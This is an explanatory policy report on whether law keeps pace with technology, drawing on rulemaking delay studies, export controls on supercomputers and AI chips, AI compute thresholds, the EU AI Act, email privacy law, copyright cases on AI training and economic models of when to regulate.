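| 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| One year | About 90% | About 65% |

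Rulemaking had clearly slowed, but Yackee and Yackee thought the evidence for ossification was weak, because about 90% of the later rules were final within roughly two years and only 17 rules in the whole collection took five years or more. The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed almost the same share of its proposals, 88% compared with 89% earlier.

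Some of the added time may have been well spent. At the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, the average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer the public's comments. In 1959 the agency could dismiss comments in one sentence saying it had considered all relevant matters.

Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long argued that ossification was real, replied in the same journal with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He objects that the study starts timing rules too late. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal, since courts may reject a final rule that differs too much from it. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after. Pierce also argues that the thousands of routine rules in the study obscure the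 few that matter most. He believes ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, which he roughly equates with the hundred or so economically significant rules that agencies issue each year.

The first objection is right that the rules took longer than measured, but it overstates how much longer. Pierce applies the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years, but those EPA rules were unusually technical. OSHA's standards spent an average of 54 months in preparation and 39 after the proposal. At that ratio, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken just under five in total. Neither ratio is likely to fit routine rules about national parks, which Pierce himself says were never ossified.

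The second objection is stronger, particularly for new technology. A rule on AI would probably be controversial and expensive, so the slow cases are a better guide than the average to how long it would take. But Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically measured a large sample of important rules. There is good evidence that important rules take years, but little evidence that they take longer than they used to. OSHA's averages rose in the 1990s and then fell.

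Other research is also divided. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect could reverse for proposals that had waited a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and delay. Febrizio (2022) suggests that agencies now issue fewer rules partly because they combine more into each one. If so, a longer wait for each rule doesn't necessarily mean less regulation.

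Delay also seems to be concentrated in a few places. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which takes the sceptical side, gives an overall median of 13 months, but about two and a half years for the EPA's air-pollution office and a decade for four OSHA rules. Generalising from OSHA would therefore exaggerate delay across the government.

### Emergency laws and arms talks

Legislatures can move far faster when they have to. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. The president signed the law 13 days later, even though the House of Representatives had rejected a first version. In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion, eight days after senators introduced their bill. That same month, the British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in six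 days.

Agencies can also move faster by skipping the proposal stage if they have good cause, such as a public health emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 55 major rules that agencies issued this way, or under similar exceptions, in response to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic, they issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. The pandemic rules were less likely to include an estimate of their economic effects, but agencies asked for comments afterwards on nearly all the interim rules in the GAO's sample.

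These cases show that the usual timetable for passing laws is partly a choice, but not that a legislature could regulate a new technology in a week. In both crises the damage was already obvious, and the laws mainly provided money and emergency powers, which legislators can agree on more quickly than technical standards. A government trying to act before a technology does harm has no such emergency to unite its legislators.

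International rules can take much longer than either. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussions at the United Nations, governments agreed to develop rules within two years on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended without a firm commitment to limit the weapons.

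Faster procedures would have done little to resolve this disagreement. States that expect to gain from a weapon have a reason to delay rules on it, and they benefit more from the delay as the weapon improves.

### What happens during a 40-month procedure

The usual way to dramatise the gap is to calculate how much a technology improves while a law is going through. For a 40-month procedure, about as long as the slower EU ones, the growth formula 2^(t/d) gives:

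- with a doubling time of two years, 2^(40/24), or about 3.2-fold
- with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 2^(40/3.6), or about 2,200-fold

Over the 17 months of an average first-reading procedure, a measure that doubles at the usual Moore's law rate grows 1.6-fold, while one that doubles at the rate METR recently estimated for AI time horizons grows 26-fold. The same piece of legislation would therefore seem slightly late or hopelessly late depending on which technology, and which measure of it, someone chose.

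At the faster rate, the time horizon would grow about 60 million-fold over the 93 months an average OSHA standard takes. A time horizon of one hour would become 60 million hours, or about 30,000 years of full-time work. The trend would almost certainly change, or the measure lose its meaning, long before then, so this figure is not a sound basis for planning.

Even a correct figure wouldn't measure how much harm goes ungoverned. That depends on roughly three things:

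ungoverned harm = number of uses × average harm per use × share that existing law doesn't cover

Suppose people use a product a million times a year, and one use in 10,000 causes $5,000 of damage, for a total of $500,000 a year. If courts and regulators can already deal with 80% of that damage, the other $100,000 is ungoverned. That figure would stay the same if the product became 2,200 times more capable, as long as people used it as often and it was no more dangerous. But if the product didn't improve and use grew to 100 million times a year, the ungoverned damage would be $10 million.

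Improvements in a technology can reduce harm or increase it. A better driverless car may have fewer accidents, while an AI model that gets slightly better at biology may become able to help someone make a weapon. That small gain would matter more than the 2,200-fold gain in the example.

Existing general laws also cover risks that technology statutes do not. While OSHA spends years on a standard, American employers must still keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards. The GAO describes how OSHA used this general duty in 2009 against a large retailer after uncontrolled holiday crowds crushed a worker to death. But OSHA acted only after the worker had died, which shows the weakness of relying on general duties.

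### Measuring law against the spread of a technology

If harm grows with use, the time it takes to make a law should be compared with the time it takes a technology to spread. For most of the past two centuries, technologies spread slowly. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Even an OSHA standard that takes 93 months, or just under eight years, is quick by comparison.

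The 45-year figure is an average over rich and poor countries and over technologies as different as steamships and the internet. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies had arrived much faster than older ones. The figure also measures when a technology reaches a country, and most of the population may not use it until many years later. A legislator in a rich country would therefore see a new technology sooner than the 45-year average, but might have years to deal with it before most people use it.

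The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how soon that happens.

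Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Someone who measured only the rate of discovery would expect patients to benefit much sooner than they will.

Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that governments can relax. They want to know whether drug testing could be made faster and more efficient, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they think defences can't depend only on making the models behave well.

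Their evidence on the pace of change is incomplete. The post announces a new research organisation that plans to measure how AI spreads, so the claim about human and organisational change is more a starting assumption than a finding. They report one relevant test, in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But that test measured what AI can do, and a better model could overturn the result without any organisation changing.

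Technologies also spread slowly partly because of the law. New drugs reach patients slowly because regulators require trials, and driverless taxis need permits in each new city. In areas that already have strict regulators, lawmakers have more time to respond to a new technology because earlier laws slow its spread. If a government relaxed these rules because AI was spreading slowly in medicine, it would remove one of the causes of that slow spread.

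### Harm that doesn't wait for wide use

Consumer AI faces few such barriers. People already had phones and internet connections when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about four years more than a billion people, roughly one in eight, were using AI. That is very fast compared with the technologies Comin and Hobijn studied.

If the EU had proposed a law on chatbots the day ChatGPT came out, a 20-month procedure would have ended in July 2024 and a 40-month one in March 2026. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI by the second date. For harms that come from everyday use, such as bad medical advice, a slow law would therefore have arrived late whether it is compared with how fast AI spread or with how fast it improved.

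The number of users is a poor measure of how much depends on the technology. A person who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as one who uses AI all day at work, and the total doesn't show whether a hospital would let AI choose a treatment. AI can spread quickly among consumers while spreading slowly in medicine, and the two uses may need different timetables for regulation.

Cyberattacks are a harder problem for the diffusion argument, because one capable attacker can harm thousands of organisations that have never used AI. Suppose a software supplier publishes a fix for a security flaw, and half of the remaining users install it each month. If an attacker needs three months to write a program that exploits the flaw, one computer in eight will still be exposed. If AI cuts the work to a day, nearly all of them will be, an almost eightfold increase that requires only the attacker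 to adopt AI.

The harm in this example is worse because people and organisations change slowly. The number of PCs still running Windows 10 suggests that many owners update more slowly than the example assumes. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience partly answers the problem, since faster updates would protect people whatever tools attackers had. But organisations would have to start updating faster before the attacks came.

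A more general objection is that future AI may not face the old limits at all. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular largely because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring changes of a different order. If AI could reorganise a company or run a government office, human habits would hold it back less. But the owners would still have to allow it, and in some fields the law would too.

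A legislature can therefore base its timetable on how a harm occurs. If a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, the total harm grows with the number of employers who use it, so officials can judge how urgent a rule is by watching adoption. But if a model can help one person attack a power grid, officials will get no warning from adoption figures, and any rule has to be in force before the first such model is available.

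## Case histories of laws that met changing technology

A law can have trouble with a new technology without being out of date. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the trouble into four types:

- A gap, where an activity needs a rule and has none. The first railways brought new dangers for workers and neighbours, and governments had to decide whether to pass special laws.
- Uncertainty, where nobody can tell how a rule applies. Once doctors could fertilise an egg outside the body, "mother" could mean the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth.
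- Bad fit, where a rule catches things it shouldn't or misses things it should catch. American courts used to accept a business record only if it was the original entry. Computers overwrite the original, so sound records failed the test until many courts changed it.
- Obsolescence, where a rule has lost its point. People may have stopped doing what it regulates, the reason for it may have gone, or enforcing it may have become too expensive. Some American states made farmers fence cattle out, so that herds could roam. Cheap barbed wire let farmers enclose the land, and the same law no longer kept it open.

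Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of the usual advice to write laws that don't favour any particular technology. A law that requires one kind of brake shuts out better ones, so a legislator might instead require every car to stop within a set distance. That treats today's brakes equally, but it would still ban a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A law that told carmakers to preserve human life would cover every invention but give them no useful instructions. She concludes that courts, agencies and law-reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules, however well they are drafted.

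### Export limits on fast computers

The US government restricts exports of very fast computers because the same machines that forecast the weather can also help design weapons. In the 1990s officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An operation is a single step, such as adding two numbers. "Theoretical" means that officials calculated the figure from a machine's design instead of timing the machine on real tasks.

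Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set limit. The table combines figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The first two limits applied to exports in general, and the others to civilian buyers in countries of concern, such as China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
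| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

The rule was based on the assumption that only a few unusual machines had great computing power. Until the 1990s this was roughly true, and American firms made nearly all of them. Then ordinary processors caught up. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the government's 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

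By 2000 officials were in effect raising the limit to keep up with the mass market. According to GAO, they asked the industry what it would be selling within six months and set the limit slightly higher. They expected a widely available machine with eight processors to reach 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so they chose 28,000. The official reason, given in the Federal Register (2000), was that computers up to this speed were too common for any lower limit to be enforceable.

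Congress had made it harder for the rules to keep up with computers. Under a 1997 law, exporters also had to notify the government before selling machines above a separate level to countries of concern, and any increase in that level took effect only 180 days after the President reported it to Congress. The level rose to 12,500 MTOPS on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later the President told Congress that it needed to rise to 28,000, which it did the following February.

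A higher limit couldn't solve the other problem: the rule covered only single machines. Engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one. GAO reported that clusters of uncontrolled parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A government weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Another laboratory pointed out that a cluster is easier to build than to run, since its owners had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's own software did. The limit may therefore still have been useful, but less than one would assume from the number alone.

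In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule was a bad fit because it was both too broad and too narrow, covering office machines but missing clusters. MTOPS treated every manufacturer alike, so it was neutral in the sense most drafters intend, but it still went out of date.

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not replace it until April 2006. The delay was partly technical. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), every alternative suggested since 1999 was hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The delay was also partly political. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but the 1997 law required them, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against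 repealing its provisions. The United States also coordinates its controls with about 40 countries, which agreed in December 2002 to raise the limit on their shared list to 190,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) added the change to the US list a year later.

The 2006 measure counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, which matter most in scientific work, and gives more weight to machines with vector processors. These apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and at the time they were typical of specially built supercomputers. The formula is

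adjusted performance = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

where V is the peak speed of a machine's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of calculations a second. The new limit was 0.75. A vector machine reached it at a speed of about 0.83 trillion, while a machine built from ordinary processors could run at 2.5 trillion without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the world's fastest computers.

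The same rule also removed some old limits. One, in a provision on licence procedures, was still 500 MTOPS because officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main limit. Another, for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. Such a low limit could still work if the aim was to keep nearly all computers from those countries, because nearly every computer exceeded it.

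Neither side could show how much harm the delay did. Manufacturers said that the limits handed sales to foreign rivals, but GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* reported that American firms had named no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries of concern. The effect on security is just as unclear. Congress had told the President to assess every significant military use of the machines he released, but GAO found that his August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known uses and didn't say how any of them would affect the United States. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for more thorough analysis, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new formula also fell short of what Congress required. The clearest waste was in enforcement. In January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of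 exported computers, and some of those machines were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

### Export limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government used a similar rule to restrict exports of AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed (trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of each number in bits) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was based on the assumption that chips with slow connections would be of little use for training large AI models, since thousands of chips have to share their results.

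Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Officials took a year to close this route, which they did in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and adding one for computing speed per unit of chip area. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the connection limit had not prevented serious work. Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a much slower chip whose very fast memory suits it to running finished models.

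Bennett Moses separates inventions such as the railway, which people developed for their own reasons, from tax loopholes, which lawyers design to escape a rule. The A800 was closer to a loophole, so it was not a case of general progress overtaking a rule. When a regulator writes an exact number into a rule, engineers know exactly what to build to get around it, and the same problem would arise in an industry where nothing else was changing.

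The 2022 rule also left a gap, because it controlled where chips went but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres abroad and using them over the internet. It took four years to correct this. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

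### Compute thresholds for AI models

Governments also use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs special rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same figure in their laws on the most advanced AI.

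These thresholds count the total number of operations used in training, whereas MTOPS measured speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, but ten thousand of them running continuously would take less than 12 days.

The reasoning behind the thresholds is that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Measuring computing also has a practical advantage over testing the model itself, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

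A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective as spending grows. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, only a few models exceeded it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth is a fault if legislators wanted to watch only the handful of leading models, because the threshold will soon cover far too many. But if they believed that any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous, a growing count means that there are more dangerous models.

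Better algorithms cause the opposite error, and they weaken the measure for either purpose. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, the training needed to match a model that took 10^25 operations falls after t months to

10^25 / 2^(t/8)

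After three years, the computing needed is about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is 14 months, the new model would need a sixth of the original computing, and if it is 5 months, less than a hundredth. A model as able as the ones that worried legislators in 2023 can therefore fall well below the threshold in 2026.

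The total also leaves out the computing that a model uses after training. A developer can improve results without a larger training run by letting a model reason for longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

So the thresholds have the same flaw as MTOPS, catching ordinary models while missing efficient ones. But the AI Act should be easier to correct, because the Commission can change the threshold and apply the stricter duties to a model below it without waiting for a new law. The harms are still mostly hypothetical. They would be unnecessary paperwork for the developer of an unremarkable model, and no early warning about a dangerous one.

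### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their purpose, banning a few uses, placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and leaving most others alone. This approach depended on each system having a purpose that its maker knew. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. People could use the same model to write a poem or rank job applicants, and its developer might never learn which they had done.

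Under Bennett Moses's scheme, this was a gap, and negotiators filled it before the law was finished. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models, and the final agreement of December 2023 included separate rules for them, with the 10^25 threshold. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. The delay had one benefit, because if the EU had passed the law in its average time of 20 months, it would have finished in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and too early to address it sensibly.

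Once the Act was in force, companies had until a set date to comply with each group of rules. In 2026 the EU postponed two of those dates.

| Rules | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

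The rules for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT came out. The rules for hiring tools were in the original proposal but will not apply until more than six and a half years after it.

When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it said companies lacked the means to comply. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would define, for example, an adequate test for bias. Some governments had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business, and campaign groups accused it of giving in to the industry.

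None of these reasons is that AI had changed too fast for the Act's text. The EU had to rewrite one part of the Act because of new technology, and that part took effect on time. The delay applies to the part that had changed least. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, though European laws on discrimination and personal data already cover some of the same harm.

### The 180-day rule for stored email

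In 1986, when the US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, few Americans used email. Those who did usually downloaded their messages to their own computers, and storage was too expensive for providers to keep copies for long. The act required investigators to get a warrant for any message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. A judge grants a warrant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For older messages, a subpoena or a weaker court order was enough, because Congress considered a message left with a provider for six months to be more or less abandoned.

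Storage then became cheap. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte for every user, and suggested that nobody would need to delete a message again. People began to leave years of private correspondence with their providers, and each message lost its full protection after 180 days. This is the purest case of obsolescence among these laws, because the rule was still clear but the reason for it had gone.

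A federal appeals court made the main correction in December 2010, when it ruled that the US Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. Federal agents investigating Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements, had used a subpoena and a court order to get about 27,000 of his emails from his provider. The decision bound only four states, but the large providers soon insisted on warrants across the country. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason to treat older email differently.

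Congress still didn't repeal the rule. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a warrant requirement in April 2016, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Although hardly anyone disputed that the technology had changed, opposition from one agency and a few senators was enough to stop the bill. The agency was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. It can't apply for criminal warrants and wanted to keep a way of getting email.

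The court's correction came six years after Gmail launched, and Congress has left the old wording in place for four decades. The delay harmed people whose email investigators read without a warrant, and nobody knows how many there were. Warshak won on this point but gained little from it. The court let prosecutors keep the emails as evidence because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

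### Copyright law and AI training

Copyright law has worked better for AI, although it doesn't mention the technology. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". The Copyright Act of 1976 requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Judges have since applied these factors to video recorders and search engines, and now to AI training.

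The leading case involves Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* traces the dispute to 2014, when few lawyers had heard of AI. The start-up ROSS Intelligence trained a rival search tool partly on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas changed his mind, according to the ABA Journal, and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

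Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that the judges spent much of the June 2026 appeal hearing on two old questions: whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether it had transformed the material into something new. On 29 September the court ruled against ROSS. The Rio Times (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, explains that the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, which produces new text or images, so the ruling didn't settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Two California judges had found in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, though one added that such copying will often be illegal.

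This is an example of what Bennett Moses calls uncertainty. Everyone agreed that copyright law applied, but it was unclear what the law required. Judges could use the fair use factors without waiting for Congress because the factors concern purposes and markets, which still exist with AI.

The ROSS case took more than six years from lawsuit to appeal ruling, about twice as long as the EU took to write and adopt the AI Act. ROSS shut down early in 2021 because of the cost of the case, before it could learn whether its product was legal. During those six years, other AI companies trained several generations of models without knowing whether doing so was legal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books.

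Some writers see the flexibility of general law as a reason to pass fewer laws about technology. Dickinson (2026) argues that new inventions provoke fear and then hurried statutes, which replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for free markets, gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline negligent and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm wants legislators to identify a danger and show why current law can't address it before they write a new rule.

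The email and export cases support the claim that rules written for specific technologies are brittle. But export controls also show the limits of relying on negligence law instead. Negligence law works because people who have been harmed can sue, and when a rival government buys a supercomputer, there is no injured customer to do so. A state needs a rule in advance for that kind of risk, and exporters need to know exactly which machines it covers.

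Broad wording also causes problems. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, agrees that AI mostly falls within existing fields of law. But he points to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s law that, read literally, exposed people to jail for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court narrowed it only in 2021. He also gives examples of small gaps that require amendments before ships and cars can operate without people. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and the traffic laws of many places make it an offence to leave a car unattended.

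### Whether these cases are typical

Meg Leta Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, rejects the usual account that a technology arrives, existing law fails and legislators hurry to catch up. She argues that if the technology itself caused this sequence, it would appear in every country that adopts the technology, which it does not.

Computers are her best example. The German state of Hesse passed a law on automated data processing in 1970, and Sweden, West Germany and France had national laws by 1978. The United States had much the same machines and discussed the same fears, but it passed only narrower laws, for federal agencies and credit records among others. Computers therefore seem to have outrun the law if one studies only the United States, while the law seems early if one studies Sweden. Legal responses to cameras also differed by country. American lawyers trace their right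 to privacy to an 1890 article that complained about instant photography. Kodak's camera then cost $25, and the $1 model that put photography within most people's reach came out ten years later. In 1867, a French court had already protected the novelist Alexandre Dumas from the sale of embarrassing photographs.

A writer can therefore make law look slow or quick by choosing the country and the technology. This is a serious objection to any claim about how often laws fail. The four troubled laws described above are well known because they had trouble. Three also set an exact number (an operating speed, an amount of training or a count of days), and rules of that kind are the most likely to become outdated.

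Jones is also largely right about causes. Technology created the mismatch in the email and computer cases, but it lasted as long as it did because the Senate wouldn't vote in one case and the House refused to repeal a law in the other. Jones builds on law professor Jack Balkin's warning, also quoted by Kaminski (2023), that it may be unhelpful to "freeze certain features of use" and call them essential. The 180-day rule did this. Providers could already store email in 1986, and the biggest change since then is that people keep it.

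Her objection has less force against the individual cases. GAO reported that unlicensed parts could make a machine two and a half times faster than the legal limit, and that comparison would hold however many other laws were working well. Her test also refutes only the idea that a technology forces the same legal change everywhere, and a legislature can fall behind in one country even if another has kept up. She too chose her examples. Five technologies that met different laws in different places are enough to disprove a universal rule, but they can't show how common delay is. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of laws and following each one to see whether it failed.

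## Economic models of when to regulate

Even an accurate count of how often laws fall behind technology would not show when a government should act. Waiting may be the best choice if an early rule would probably be wrong, though an early rule may be worth having even if it soon needs replacing. Economists compare early and late rules by estimating how much harm a rule prevents, what it costs and what officials can learn by waiting. Their models differ on whether faster change calls for more caution or less.

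### Collingridge's dilemma

These models address the dilemma that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a government can steer a technology easily only before it knows the effects. By the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and other technologies depend on the original design, so changing it is slow and expensive.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats the pacing problem as a separate difficulty that makes this dilemma worse. The dilemma can arise even when technology changes slowly. A city that spends 50 years building its suburbs around the car will find it very hard to go back, however slowly cars improve. Faster change shortens the period in which officials know enough to act and can still do so cheaply.

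Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised governments to assume some of their decisions will be wrong and to prefer ones they can correct quickly and cheaply. For example, a city could license 200 driverless taxis for two years and keep its buses running. If the taxis cause accidents, the city can let the licences lapse, which would be much harder if it had sold the buses.

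Correctable options cost extra, because the city has to pay for buses and taxis at the same time. Some decisions, such as releasing an open-weight AI model, have no correctable option.

### The value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Waiting has option value only if useful information will arrive while officials can still act on it.

Suppose a new technology will cause harm of 100 with probability p, and a rule costs 10. If the harm is real, an early rule prevents 60 of it. Officials who wait adopt a rule only if the harm proves real, but by then the rule prevents only 20. The expected net benefits are:

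early rule = 60p − 10

late rule = p × (20 − 10) = 10p

Early action is better when p exceeds 20%. Just below that level, option value makes waiting better. If p is 18%, the early rule would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test with a net benefit of 0.8, but waiting has a net benefit of 1.8. Officials who wait give up some protection in exchange for an 82% chance of never having to pay for a rule.

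Faster change can move the threshold either way:

| Effect of faster change | Early rule prevents | Late rule prevents | Early action is better when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20% |
| Weakens the late rule | 60 | 5 | 17% |
| Weakens both rules | 30 | 5 | 33% |
| Weakens the early rule | 30 | 20 | 50% |

In the second and third rows, the late rule prevents less harm than it costs, so officials who wait end up doing nothing. In the second row, this makes early action more attractive. In the third, the early rule has also become obsolete and prevents only half as much harm, so officials need to be more confident of the harm before they adopt it. In the last row, officials who wait can still write a reasonably effective rule for the technology as it exists by then. An official who knows only that a technology is changing quickly therefore can't tell whether to act sooner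 or later.

In this example, Collingridge's remedy justifies early regulation at a much lower probability of harm. Suppose the early rule costs 4 to set up and another 6 to keep, and officials can repeal it before paying the 6 if the harm turns out not to be real. The rule's expected net benefit is then 60p − 4 − 6p. It beats waiting when p exceeds about 9%, compared with 20% for a rule that officials can't repeal.

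*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions are largely irreversible. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. By the same logic, the speed of AI progress matters less to a regulator than whether evidence of harm will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

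### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. Each sector of their model economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable tool does more damage when people misuse it. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely.

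A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if it is, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The lasting loss is the present value of all future damage and lost output.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as society becomes more confident. They also find that if a technology's damage would exceed its output, faster growth eventually makes slower adoption better, because the possible damage grows faster too and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth makes faster adoption better.

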